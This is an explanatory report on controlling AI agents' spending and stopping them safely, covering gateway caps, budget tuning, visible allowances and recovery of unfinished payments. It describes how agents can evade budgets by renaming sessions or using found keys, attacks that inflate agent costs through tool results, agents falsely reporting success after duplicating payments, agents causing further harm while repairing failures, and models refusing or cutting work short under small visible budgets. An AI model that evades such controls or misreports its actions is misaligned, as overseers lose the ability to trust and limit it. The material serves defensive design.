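Microsoft's comparison of existing tools lists LiteLLM's budgets as applying to projects and users, but LiteLLM also has something close to a cap per run. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes how an operator can limit a session to, say, 25 model calls and $5. LiteLLM adds the cost after each call and checks the total before the next, so a call can push spending past the cap. The sample error message shows $5.0032 spent of $5.00. The count expires after an hour by default, so an agent that resumes its session after a long pause gets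 a fresh allowance. Overnight work needs a longer period, which the operator can set.

TokenOps tries to reduce a run's spending before stopping it. At about 80% of the budget, it can switch to a cheaper model, shorten the prompt and tell the agent to answer with what it has. At the cap, it refuses all calls until an operator resumes the run. In Microsoft's tests, average spending per run fell from 6.8 cents to 1.4, and 26 of 27 runs finished within the cap, compared with 18 of 27 without controls. Microsoft was testing its own product on a small sample and didn't compare it with a simple cap. The figures don't show whether the cheaper runs produced correct answers.

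A firm can use all three kinds of cap, with the tightest on the run and the loosest on the account. The account limit then matters only when the others have failed, for example because an agent found a key that bypasses the gateway.

### Late bills

A budget based on the provider's bill reacts too late. Microsoft makes this argument against monthly caps, because the total they act on is complete only after the run has finished. Suppose the firm's spending figures arrive six hours late. The unattended agent described earlier, which spends $576 in eight hours, would spend another $432 between reaching the limit and triggering it.

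Ye and Tan cite a press account of a much larger case. For eleven days in late 2025, two of the four agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification, and the team found out from a $47,000 bill. The system had no budget limit, and nobody was monitoring its cost as it ran.

The gateway can enforce a cap without waiting for the bill, because each reply includes token counts that it can immediately multiply by its own price list. The operator can later check these calculations against the bill to find an outdated price or a key that bypasses the gateway. In Khan's simulation of a provider that reported a fifth of the true usage, comparing the ledger with the true cost after every three calls cut the average overshoot from 138% of the cap to 23%. A bill that arrives hours or days later can't limit spending in the current run, but the operator can use it to correct the estimates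 before the next one.

### Who assigns the charge

A cap counts only the spending that the gateway charges to it. In LiteLLM's session budgets, the caller names the session in each request. LiteLLM can refuse requests without a session name, but an agent can still get a new budget by changing the name, as described earlier. A harness that generates a new session name after every crash also gets a new budget each time.

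The remedy is again to identify the run by a credential the gateway issued. LiteLLM's *Setting Tag Budgets* describes two ways to apply tags, the labels that assign spending to a project or customer. The caller can tag each request, or the operator can attach the tag to a key, so that every request with that key counts against the tag's budget. For an agent, the tag belongs on the key. The simplest arrangement is a new key for each run. The program that starts the invoice agent gets a key with a $5 budget from the gateway, and the agent and all its sub-agents use that key. The agent must not have the administrator's key, because it could use that key to create new ones with new budgets.

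Even with a fixed identity, the charge may go to a different budget from the one the operator intended. LiteLLM's *Model Access Group Budgets* warns that a key with permission to use all models can call a model from a budgeted group without drawing on the group's budget. LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* explains that spending on a team's key doesn't count against the key owner's personal budget. And if LiteLLM runs without a database, it logs a warning at startup and then keeps serving requests past its overall cap. The firm can find such gaps by giving a test key a budget of one cent and making calls until the gateway refuses one.

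TokenOps has a different weak point because its check runs inside the agent's own program, in a wrapper around the code that calls the model. Unless a gateway holds the provider's key, an agent that finds the key could use it to call the model directly, and the ledger would never record the cost.

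## How tight should the limits be, and should the agent see them?

Even when a gateway holds a run to exactly $5, the firm can waste money because that cap may be too low or too high. If the invoice agent needs $5.50 on a difficult evening, the firm pays $5 for an incomplete ledger. If the agent gets stuck after spending 50 cents, the firm pays another $4.50 for nothing. A higher cap lets more difficult runs finish but makes stuck runs more expensive.

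*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects. A small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, repaired short Python programs. After each attempt, the harness reported only how many hidden tests the new version had passed. The main comparison covered 136 tasks with four runs each. In one condition, the only limit was a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens. In another, runs were capped at 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts.

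With only the safety ceiling, the model solved the task in 73.5% of runs and used an average of 10,088 tokens per run. Under the cap, it solved the task in 53.5% of runs and used an average of 630 tokens. Tokens per solved task fell almost twelvefold, from 13,720 to 1,179.

The saving from the tighter limit looks less attractive given the solutions lost. Over 1,000 runs, the looser limit would produce about 200 more solutions and use 9.5 million more tokens, or roughly 47,000 tokens per extra solution. Even if every extra token cost as much as Opus 5.5 output, an extra solution would cost less than a dollar, which most companies would gladly pay for a working repair.

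The safety ceiling also wasted tokens. Of the 144 runs that failed without the cap, 136 continued until they reached the ceiling, and they used most of the tokens. The successful runs used far fewer, so a cap between the two limits would probably have kept many of the lost solutions while using a fraction of the tokens.

### Setting a limit from past runs

An operator can look for that middle ground in the records of earlier runs. Suppose the invoice firm has run its agent on 120 evenings under a loose cap of $20, with about 40 invoices each time. A check of the ledger confirms that 100 runs completed the work. Eight stopped early on their own, and 12 got stuck and spent the full $20. Of the 100 successful runs, 75 cost no more than $2, 15 cost between $2 and $3, five between $3 and $4, four between $4 and $6, and one cost $9.

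| Cap | Successful runs it would have stopped | Total spent on the 12 stuck runs | Highest cost of each extra success, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 25 | $24 | |
| $3 | 10 | $36 | $2.47 |
| $4 | 5 | $48 | $4.40 |
| $6 | 1 | $72 | $8.50 |
| $9 | 0 | $108 | $39.00 |

Raising the cap from $4 to $6, for example, adds $24 to the cost of the stuck runs and at most $10 to the cost of the five most expensive successful ones. The firm gets four more completed evenings for at most $34, or $8.50 each.

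Of the successful runs, 95% cost $4 or less and 99% cost $6 or less. To choose between these two caps, the firm needs to know what it loses when a run that would have succeeded is stopped. If the bookkeeper has to spend half an hour finishing the work by hand, and her time is worth $30 an hour, each stopped run costs $15. The firm should then choose $6, because raising the cap costs less than $15 per extra success up to that point and $39 beyond it. If 60 runs had got stuck instead of 12, each extra success between $4 and $6 would cost up to $32.50, and the firm should stay at $4.

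Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a guide to giving Claude models a visible token allowance, recommends a similar procedure. Developers first run a representative sample of tasks without an allowance and record how many tokens each one uses. They then start with an allowance at the 99th percentile of those counts and test higher and lower values.

The upper tail of run costs is hard to estimate from a few runs. If past and future runs are alike, the chance that the next successful run will cost more than all *n* earlier ones is about 1 in *n* + 1. After 19 successful runs, a cap at the highest cost so far would still stop about one successful run in 20. Lowering that to one in 100 takes 99 runs. Nabi and colleagues also cite research in which token use varied up to thirtyfold between runs of the same coding task.

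Leaving out runs that an earlier cap stopped can distort the calculation. Under a $4 cap, only the 95 cheaper runs in the example would have finished. If the firm then took the 95th percentile of those 95, it would get the cost of the 91st cheapest run, which is less than $4. Repeating this every month would keep lowering the cap even though the work hadn't become easier. The firm should record a stopped run as "at least $4" and occasionally let runs continue under a looser cap to see what they cost to finish.

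A limit set from a percentile can also be too low for a run to start. Nabi and colleagues originally planned to set their caps this way, but on one set of programs, seven of 11 trial tasks didn't have enough budget for a first call. They switched to multiples of the number of tokens one attempt uses. Even then, they had to raise their tightest cap on the main set from 766 tokens to 1,000 because 24 of the 164 tasks couldn't start.

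### One grant per subtask and a small reserve

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses limits based on past runs to defend agents against outsiders who try to run up the bill. The design has a tight limit for each part of a task and a small reserve for runs that exceed a limit.

Before the run starts, the operator's program divides the task into a fixed set of subtasks. A refund request might become "find the order", "check that it qualifies" and "issue the refund". Each subtask has a list of permitted tools and a completion test that the agent can't read. The program uses the company's records, not the agent's claims, to decide whether a subtask is complete. It then replaces the conversation with a short list of verified facts for the next subtask, which keeps the prompt from growing.

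When a subtask opens, it receives a single grant of tokens. To calculate the grant, Chen and colleagues first work out how large a budget each subtask in a past run would have needed. This can exceed what the subtask actually spent, because the gateway reserves the highest price of each call before sending it. If *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the tokens each call used, and *q*ⱼ is the highest possible use of call *j*, then the subtask needed the largest value of

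*c*₁ + … + *c*ⱼ₋₁ + *q*ⱼ

over all its calls. Suppose three calls used 1,000, 1,200 and 800 tokens, and the gateway had to reserve 2,000 for the last one. The subtask used 3,000 tokens in total, but with a grant of 3,000 the gateway would have refused the third call. It needed 4,200.

They take the highest token need of any subtask in each past task, then find the 95th percentile of these values across all tasks. They test this figure on tasks left out of the calculation and adjust it for how far those tasks exceed it. They then grant each subtask 2% more than the adjusted figure or the most tokens its first call could use, whichever is larger. This prevents the problem Nabi and colleagues ran into, where some tasks couldn't start. But the past runs supply only one figure for each model and type of work, so a simple lookup may get as many tokens as the hardest subtask.

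The agent can't get a second grant by retrying, restarting or changing its name. A ledger outside the agent tracks every token in the run's total budget *H*:

*H* = spent + reserved for calls in flight + unspent grants + common pool + recovery reserve.

Grants come from the common pool, and unspent tokens return to it once the operator's program has verified the subtask.

The recovery reserve is 10% of the total. If a subtask uses up its grant, gets caught in a loop or has a temporary fault, the operator's program freezes it and may start a recovery attempt. For each attempt, the program builds a new prompt from verified facts and leaves out suspect material. A run can have at most three attempts, which all draw on the same reserve. The reserve is never refilled, because an attacker could then cause repeated failures to get a new allowance each time.

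Chen and colleagues tested the design on τ²-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service tasks for airlines, shops, phone companies and banks, plus a small practice domain. They used 354 tasks to set the token grants, 88 to choose the other settings and 127 for the final test. The comparison agent had the same subtasks and tools but no token grants, gateway accounting or recovery reserve.

The attacks reached the agents through their tools. One added a 128-kilobyte block of text to the conversation up to four times, another inflated a single tool result to as much as 512 kilobytes, and the third faked as many as four timeouts. The table shows the results for Qwen3.8-Flash without an attack and under each attack at its highest level.

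| Condition | Tokens per task, comparison agent | Tokens per task, Bounded Autonomy | Success, comparison agent | Success, Bounded Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 179,400 | 179,800 | 76% | 76% |
| Four blocks of added text | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% | 43% |
| One oversized tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 3 points higher | 3 points lower |
| Four fake timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% | 48% |

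Without an attack, the limits had little effect on the overall success rate, which stayed at 0.76 with Qwen and rose from 0.83 to 0.86 with a second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Changes in single domains ranged from a gain of 10 percentage points to a loss of five, but some domains had only 20 test tasks, so one task could change the rate by five points.

The token savings under attack depended on the type of attack. The design used 76.9% fewer tokens than the comparison agent when a tool result was oversized, but only 5.1% fewer when timeouts were faked. When the attack added text, the design used 22.5% fewer tokens but completed far fewer tasks, possibly because the attack could occur four times in a run that allowed only three recovery attempts. DeepSeek showed a similar pattern, using about 74% fewer tokens with the largest tool result but completing fewer tasks than the comparison agent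 under the heaviest text and timeout attacks.

The reserve made the tight grants workable. Averaged over all attack levels, recovery raised Qwen's success rate from 21% to 58% with added text, from 23% to 64% with oversized results, and from 31% to 55% with fake timeouts. The runs used only 19% to 39% of the reserve. For the invoice firm, this suggests a tight first limit and a small second allowance, released only after a program has checked what the agent has done.

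The experiment doesn't show that the firm needs such an elaborate system. The comparison agent had no token cap, so the design may be no better than a simple cap on the whole run. The gateway also limits how large tool results can be, which might explain much of the saving on oversized results. The rule for adjusting the grants needs at least 19 past tasks, but the practice domain had only three. *Bounded Autonomy* doesn't explain how the grants there were set.

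The guarantee on total spending holds even if an attacker alters what the agent reads, but not if the attacker compromises the operator's program, the gateway or the systems that verify completed work. It also requires that the agent can't bypass the gateway and that the model's provider enforces the output limit and reports usage correctly. The operator must also know the subtasks in advance and be able to check each one in a database. That works for refunds and invoices, but an agent searching for the cause of an unfamiliar software fault may not know its subtasks until it has nearly finished.

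### A cap also limits what a test can find

Limits affect judgments about what an agent can do, because a run that reaches its cap looks like a failure even if the agent would have succeeded soon after. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested models on 68 open conjectures from problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or helped popularise. Bloom chose them for their difficulty and interest. To solve one, an agent had to prove or disprove it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Each agent had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

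OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and the four other models solved none. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the test, also reports extra attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets and different agent settings. Across all attempts, it solved five conjectures, and the computing cost more than $220,000 in total. Epoch AI warns that this result is not a benchmark score, since some conjectures had more attempts than others.

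The 14 successful attempts show how the cap affects the result. The table lists how many conjectures GPT-6 Astra solved at least once at or below each cost.

| Cost of the attempt | Conjectures solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Up to $100 | 1 |
| Up to $300 | 2 |
| Up to $500 | 4 |
| Up to $1,000 | 5 |

Some of the increase comes from having several tries at each conjecture. A pricing mistake in the official run provides a cleaner comparison. OpenAI hadn't yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the harness used those of an older model, which were about half as high. Attempts that appeared to reach $300 had really cost $545 to $572. The agent solved a third conjecture in that run at a true cost of $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score because it had exceeded the $300 budget. With a limit of around $550, the official result would have been three out of 68.

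The 3% score therefore measures a model, a harness and a budget together. It doesn't show that AI, or even GPT-6 Astra, can't solve the other 66 conjectures. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 had solutions from any source, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month.

A higher cap isn't always worth the money, though. The most expensive successful attempt cost $1,384. A cap at that level would let the agent spend up to $94,000 on one attempt at each conjecture, compared with $20,400 at a $300 cap, and nearly all of the extra money would go to failed attempts. The percentile method works for invoices because most runs succeed. When 97% fail, there are too few successes to estimate how much a successful run can cost, so the operator has to decide how much a solution is worth.

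A firm faces the same problem when it tests a new model under a cap tuned for the old one. It should count runs that reached the cap separately from those in which the agent gave a wrong answer, and repeat some of the first group with a larger budget. If many of them then succeed, the cap was too low for the new model.

### Should the agent see its allowance?

The gateway enforces a cap whether or not the agent is told about it, but the agent might use its allowance better if it is told how much is left. For example, it can explore several possibilities with 90 web searches left, but should check its best guess when only three remain.

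Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested this at Google with agents that search the web to answer difficult questions. Each agent could make up to 100 searches and open up to 100 pages. After every tool result, a component called Budget Tracker added a note with the number of calls used and remaining. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets.

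The agents without the note rarely came close to their limit. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 14 searches per question, whether it was allowed 30 or 100. With the note, it used more of a small allowance.

| Allowance per tool | Note with the balance | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
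| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that the agent with the note and 10 calls matched the agent with 100 calls at 31.3% lower cost. But with the allowance held at 10 calls, the note raised the cost by about 30%. So a firm shouldn't expect a visible balance to reduce its agent's spending, because in this test the agent got better answers partly by doing more work.

It's also unclear how much of the gain came from the balance itself, because Budget Tracker gave the agent advice on how to search at different budget levels, and its note included an instruction to make the best use of its resources. Nabi and colleagues used a placebo to separate these effects in their program-repair experiment. All the runs in this comparison had an enforced cap of 1,532 tokens. In one group, the prompt stated the cap. In another, it contained a sentence of similar length that didn't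 mention a budget and said the task was one of a batch of automated evaluations. A third group received no extra sentence.

The model solved 53.5% of the tasks with no extra sentence in the prompt, 57.9% when the prompt stated the budget, and 60.7% with an irrelevant sentence as a placebo. Success with the budget stated was therefore 4.4 points higher than with no extra sentence but 2.8 points lower than with the placebo. The 95% confidence interval for the comparison with the placebo ran from a loss of 6.2 points to a gain of 0.7. Under a tighter cap, the loss was 4.2 points. A running countdown and several other wordings didn't help noticeably either.

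These results don't necessarily contradict Google's. An agent allowed only two attempts at a short repair has almost nothing to plan, while a search agent with 100 calls has many choices. The repair model was also much smaller. But the irrelevant sentence raised success by 7.2 points, far more than any gain from Budget Tracker, so at least some of Google's improvement could have come from adding any text.

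To plan well, an agent also has to judge how much work remains. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading agents to estimate their remaining budget as a range at each step, and to raise an alert when they were unlikely to finish. The agents' skill at the tasks correlated only weakly with this budget awareness (about 0.35). Lin and colleagues also found that training could improve it.

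### When a visible limit makes the agent rush

An agent that misjudges its allowance may cut its work short. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes this behavior in the company's coding agent, Devin, and calls it "context anxiety". Claude Sonnet 4.5 tracked the space left in its context window, the maximum amount of text it could process at once. It consistently underestimated that space, and its wrong estimates were very precise. When an estimate was low, the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished, even with plenty of space left.

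Cognition had to put reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt to stop the model from wrapping up early. It also enabled a context window of one million tokens but capped use at 200,000, which worked better than expected. The model then behaved normally because its estimate of the remaining space never ran low.

Cognition's report is an engineering account of a 2025 model and publishes no measurements of this effect. But Anthropic observed the same tendency in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and has warned of similar behaviour in later models. A June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Task budgets* explains that if the budget Claude sees is clearly too small, it may refuse the task, sharply reduce its scope or stop with a partial result. It advises developers who see unexpected refusals to raise the budget before changing anything else.

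Showing the agent its remaining budget therefore makes most sense when the budget is comfortably large and the agent has real choices about how to spend it, such as a research agent deciding which leads to follow. The invoice agent works through a fixed list of files, so seeing the balance would do little to help it plan and might lead it to skip the last few invoices. A firm can test the effect by comparing three sets of runs under the same cap: one with the balance, one with an irrelevant sentence, and one with neither.

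### The displayed balance and the ledger

Any balance the agent sees should be a copy, separate from the ledger that the gateway enforces. If the copy is wrong, the agent may plan badly, but it can't spend more than the ledger allows.

Anthropic's countdown is a display of this kind, which the company describes as "a soft hint, not a hard cap". Claude may exceed it to avoid interrupting an action halfway. For a hard limit, Anthropic recommends adding *max_tokens*, which cuts off a reply at a set length. That setting applies to each request separately, so the operator also needs a cap on the whole run to stop an agent from running up an unlimited bill through repeated requests.

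The countdown also doesn't track the bill, because it counts each piece of text once, when the model generates or first reads it, while the provider charges for the whole prompt every time the harness sends it. In the 50-step coding run described earlier, the countdown would fall by only about 100,000 tokens. Multiplying that by the input price suggests a bill of 40 cents, but without caching the input alone would cost $10.80.

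A faulty display can make the agent act as if it has less budget left than it does, or more. According to the June version of the guide, the countdown falls too fast if a developer resends the full conversation and also subtracts past usage, and Anthropic warns that Claude then finishes early. In the Erdős test, the budget tool showed too much money left. It displayed about $140 still available when GPT-6 Astra had actually spent $300. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that the model paced its work by the wrong figure and might have behaved differently with the right one. The enforced limit relied on the same stand-in prices, so the error also let the runs overspend. Recalculating the costs afterwards at the actual prices corrected the score, but the extra money had already been spent.

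Cognition deliberately gave its agent an apparent limit of a million tokens and a real limit of 200,000, so that the agent would stop rushing. But an agent planning around the higher figure could reach the real limit in the middle of something important. An operator can avoid this by showing the agent slightly less than its true allowance, such as $4.50 of a $5 budget, which leaves some money to finish what it is doing.

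Where the balance appears in the prompt affects the cost. Providers can reuse a cached prompt only up to the first change, and Anthropic warns that a new budget figure invalidates any cached text that includes it. At Opus 5.5 prices, reading a 100,000-token prompt from the cache costs 2 cents, while storing it again costs 50 cents. A balance at the top of the prompt that changes at every step would therefore make each call's input up to 25 times as expensive. Budget Tracker avoids this by adding the latest figure after each tool result, where the text is new anyway.

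## What becomes of unfinished work when a run is stopped?

When an agent reaches its limit partway through a task, someone has to deal with the unfinished work. Stopping the agent prevents new actions but doesn't cancel those already under way. An opinion piece in Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. The instruction may remain in force after the agent stops, so the business has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop.

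### Four moments in one payment

Suppose the invoice firm also lets its agent pay suppliers, and the agent sends the gateway a request to pay invoice 2041, for $840. The gateway logs the request and sends the instruction to the bank. The bank moves the money and returns a confirmation, which the gateway logs. The agent then marks the invoice as paid in the firm's ledger. The bookkeeper could stop the run at any point in this sequence.

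| When the stop comes | Where the money is | What the bookkeeper should check |
|---|---|---|
| Before the gateway sends the instruction | With the firm | That no copy is waiting in a queue or for approval |
| While the instruction is in flight | Unknown | The bank's record, and whether the bank can still cancel the payment |
| After the bank pays, but before the ledger shows it | With the supplier | The bank's record against the ledger, so that she can add the missing entry |
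| After the ledger shows the payment | With the supplier | Whether the payment was right in the first place |

The third case is dangerous because the next run will find the invoice still marked unpaid and pay it again. In the fourth, the records agree, but the payment may still be wrong. If the bookkeeper stopped the agent because a forged invoice had changed a supplier's bank details, the money may have gone to a thief, and she should call the bank immediately.

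The firm's own log can distinguish the second case from the third only if the confirmation reached the gateway before the stop. Otherwise, the log shows a payment request with no reply, whether or not the bank has paid.

### When no answer arrives

Agents face the same uncertainty whenever a call times out. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how nine models handle it, using simulated services such as billing and email. A hidden record of every completed action showed whether the agent had repeated one.

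In some tests, the service carried out the request but its reply was lost. The six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of these cases, because they usually looked up the result before trying again. In other tests, the request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, and the same models repeated the action in 56% of cases. Typically, they checked before the first request had taken effect, found nothing and sent a second, so both went through. Across all the tests, agents reported success in 90% of the cases where they had duplicated an action.

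Waiting before the second attempt prevents a duplicate only if the operator knows how long a request can be delayed. If the bookkeeper resends the payment after ten minutes, a first payment delayed by eleven minutes will go through too. Li tested delays from 40 seconds to two hours, and 16% of cases ended in a duplicate even when the harness waited up to an hour before checking. So the bookkeeper shouldn't treat a payment's absence from the bank's list as proof that it failed. She needs a final status from the bank, such as "rejected" or "cancelled".

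### Stop categories for machines and agents

The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop. According to Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, category 0 stops a robot by removing its power immediately, category 1 brings it to an orderly stop and then removes the power, and category 2 stops it and leaves the power on. The choice depends on a risk assessment and on what the machine has to do, according to Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1*.

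For an agent, "power" means its access to the model and tools and its ability to run programs.

| Category | What the operator does to the agent | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0: cut power at once | Refuses every call, revokes the credentials and forces the processes to end | The agent is deleting files or following an attacker's instructions |
| 1: stop under control, then cut power | Refuses new work, lets the current operation finish, then takes the category 0 measures | The agent has used up its budget or is making slow, harmless mistakes |
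| 2: stop and keep power | Pauses the agent but keeps its credentials and conversation | The agent is waiting for an answer from the bookkeeper |

Category 2 is unsuitable for shutdown in the event of danger, according to *Stop Category*, a reference page from the sensor maker wenglor. A paused agent still has its credentials, so it can act again if a software fault or an attacker ends the pause.

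Category 1 is harder to judge. In the United States, the machine-safety standard NFPA 79 allowed only category 0 emergency stops until a 2002 revision added category 1, according to Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops*. An abrupt stop isn't always safer, because a machine can keep moving after it loses power. Schneider Electric's *Definitions BDDA250D*, a page from a product manual, warns people to stay out of the area while a machine coasts to a halt. Similarly, a payment in progress can reach the supplier after the agent has lost all access.

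### A grace period needs its own deadline

A category 1 stop gives the agent a grace period. This is reasonable if a half-finished operation would do more harm than a few more seconds of work, and if the operator has no reason to think the agent is under attack. The gateway can make the grace period safer by accepting only calls that complete an operation already under way. The agent could then record the $840 payment but couldn't start another.

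The deadline has to work even if the orderly stop fails. ManualsLib's *1.1.3 Protective stop and emergency stop*, a copy of the maker's manual, describes a robot controller that uses the motors to brake the machine and cuts their power after about one second. For an agent, the supervisor should start a clock when the operator orders the stop. As with a lease, the agent must have no way to extend the time.

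The grace period should last slightly longer than the operation usually takes. If recording a payment takes two calls of two seconds each, ten seconds is plenty.

### Operations that are safe to repeat

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting invoice 2041 to "paid" is idempotent, but sending $840 isn't. A payment service can make sending money safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to each request. The service carries out a request with a given key once and answers any repeat with the original result. If the bank supports such keys, the bookkeeper can resend the payment under the same key without risking a second transfer.

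When Li offered keys for every action that needed one, the share of cases with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. Among requests still in flight, none of the 432 retries with the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or made up a new one for the retry.

The gateway should therefore assign the key. In a small pilot in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026), a model supplied its own keys while it continued 17 partly completed jobs. It often gave a new key to an operation it had already carried out, and the keys did not detectably reduce harm. Calculating the key from the content of the request can make a legitimate payment look like a duplicate, because a firm may really owe the same supplier $840 twice. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* also applied this method to recorded runs. It would have caught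 every harmful action in about half of the harmful cases, but it would also have matched actions that the task required. A key based on the invoice number avoids both problems, as long as the firm pays each invoice in one instalment.

An idempotency key prevents a second payment but doesn't show whether the first one succeeded. Xu (2026) demonstrated this in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* by crashing an agent's software just after it had changed an outside system. When the software had only keys and a log, 100 such crashes led to no duplicates, but it couldn't determine the outcome in any of them. The full version also compared its log with the outside system's records (reconciliation) and recovered in all 300 recovery tests.

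Xu's full version handled about one-seventh as many operations per second as a version without safeguards. The tests replayed stored model replies, so the slowdown should matter less for an agent that waits seconds for each reply. The software did not mark an action as finished unless it had a saved record of it. When Xu made record-saving fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved, and someone would have had to check them by hand. The experiment used one computer and a simulated outside system, so the exact figures may not hold for a bank.

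### Checkpoints and compensating actions

A checkpoint is a saved state from which later work can continue. If the agent saves one after each invoice and stops at the 23rd, the next run can start there without paying to process the first 22 again. But a checkpoint restores only the agent's own state. If it was saved before the $840 payment, the restarted agent will treat the invoice as unpaid. Li describes AgentRewind, a system that returns an agent's conversation and files to an earlier point but treats outside calls as irreversible and takes their results from a log. *Bounded Autonomy*, discussed in the previous section, likewise starts each recovery attempt from verified facts.

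To correct a wrong payment, the operator needs a compensating action, meaning a new one that offsets the first. A refund does this but may not repair everything. Li counts a duplicate as a failure even if the agent later reverses it, because "a refunded double charge was still charged", and the customer may have paid an overdraft fee in the meantime. If the agent has sent a confidential email, no similar action can offset it.

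Compensation also requires knowing which actions took effect. If the bookkeeper asks a supplier to return a payment that never arrived, she creates a second error. A refund can time out like any other payment, so it needs its own key.

An agent left to repair the damage may do further harm, even though it has the history of the run. Trofimov and Novikov studied this in AppWorld, a set of simulated shopping, payment and messaging apps in which agents work by writing short programs. When a program fails halfway, its earlier actions remain in effect, but the agent sees only an error message. Trofimov and Novikov confirmed 143 such cases with a clear outcome. In 30 of them, the agent did further harm as it tried to continue, and that harm always remained at the end of the run. After weighting the sample, they estimated the rate at 24.6%, with a 95% interval of 15.6% to 34.4%.

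Twenty of the 30 cases involved duplicates. In four others, the agent deleted something unrelated to the task, such as the contents of a shopping cart that existed before the run. In the remaining six, it made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. A monitor that checked only for repeated calls would have missed most of the non-duplicate harm. Most of the confirmed cases came from the shopping app and few came from the newest models, so the rate is weak evidence of how a current agent would handle invoices. Still, the firm should treat repairs by the agent as new work, with a short list of permitted actions and a check of the result.

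### Keeping the evidence

A forced stop can destroy the information needed to explain what went wrong. The gateway's log survives on another machine, but the conversation and temporary files may disappear with the agent's process. Once the gateway has cut off access, the supervisor can freeze the process and copy its memory and working folder before ending it. If a local script is deleting files, the supervisor should freeze the script first.

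The copy also matters for the restart. If a hostile invoice caused the trouble and nobody finds it, the next run will read the same file and may do the same thing again.

### Who may restart the agent

After a category 0 stop, a machine needs a reset to its initial state, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*. For an agent, blocking automatic relaunch keeps the stop in force, but someone still has to decide when it is safe to continue. Gulf News recommends deciding before an incident who may approve a restart, and checking unfinished transactions before restarting. At the invoice firm, the bookkeeper could reconcile the payments while the person who maintains the agent confirms that the cause of the stop is gone. One of them then clears the stop flag. Any payment with an unknown outcome stays blocked until the bank gives a final answer, even if the agent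 resumes other work.

### Counters that survive a restart

Suppose the agent crashes after spending $4.80 of its $5 budget. If the restart sets the counter to zero, the agent gets another $5, and ten such crashes would cost $48 without any run exceeding the limit. The counter should therefore track total spending across all runs of the task, here the evening's forty invoices. Counts of payments, rejected entries and recovery attempts should also carry over between runs.

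*Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for agents that find their own work and do it in repeated rounds with nobody watching. Most safety checks start afresh with each task. If a check stops 95% of attacks and its failures are independent, an attacker who tries once per round has a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 rounds.

Their design keeps its counters outside the agent and never resets them during the whole series of rounds. They prove that the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions, such as payments nobody approved, is then at most

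*B* + *m* − 1 + *m*/*δ*.

Here *B* is the number of suspicious actions that halts the agent, and *m* is the largest number of irreversible actions possible in one round. A program can count unauthorised actions that break a fixed rule. The count can stand at *B* − 1 at one check, and up to *m* more actions can follow before the next, so the total can reach *B* + *m* − 1. Other actions satisfy the rules even though the operator never intended them, and a second model has to detect these. If the probability that it flags a round containing such an action is at least *δ*, the agent is halted after an average of at most 1/*δ* such rounds, with up to *m* actions in each.

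With *B* = 3, *m* = 2 and *δ* = 0.5, the limit is eight actions, whether the agent works for ten rounds or 10,000. The proof rests on three assumptions:

- Every irreversible action passes through one gate that counts it, and no round contains more than *m* of them.
- The second model's detection rate never falls below *δ*, whatever the attacker does, and any detection halts the agent.
- No attacker, restart or return to an earlier checkpoint can lower the count of suspicious actions.

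A restart that resets the count to zero breaks the third assumption. Rule-breaking actions alone could then reach four per restart, or 400 over 100 restarts. The second assumption is the hardest to verify. Wu and colleagues attacked their own system in 18 ways but didn't establish a value for *δ*. If *δ* were 0.05, the last term alone would be 40.

They also found that letting a warning fade is risky. In one test, a suspicious event set a risk score to 0.8, and the system blocked a sensitive task while the score was at least 0.5. The score fell by 30% in each quiet round, to 0.56 after one and 0.39 after two. An attacker who waited one round never succeeded, but one who waited two succeeded 97% of the time. When the score didn't fade, attackers never succeeded, even after waiting four rounds, the longest wait tested.

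Across 1,000 simulated attacks, the full design let 0.1% succeed, compared with 88.4% to 97.6% for the alternatives, and still completed 96.9% of ordinary target tasks. But each type of attack broke a rule that one part of the design was meant to enforce, so the result shows that those parts work but doesn't predict how the design would handle other attacks. Wu and colleagues also ran the experiment only once, with one set of models.

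Attackers can exploit a warning that never fades. In test episodes where the attacker aimed only to trigger the warning, the agent never completed its full set of tasks, because the design had no way to clear the warning. Wu and colleagues recommend a verified clearance that covers only a specific part of the work. The invoice firm could handle its budget in the same way. If the owner approves another $2 for the remaining invoices, the counter should show $4.80 spent out of $7, leaving the agent $2.20 instead of a fresh $5.

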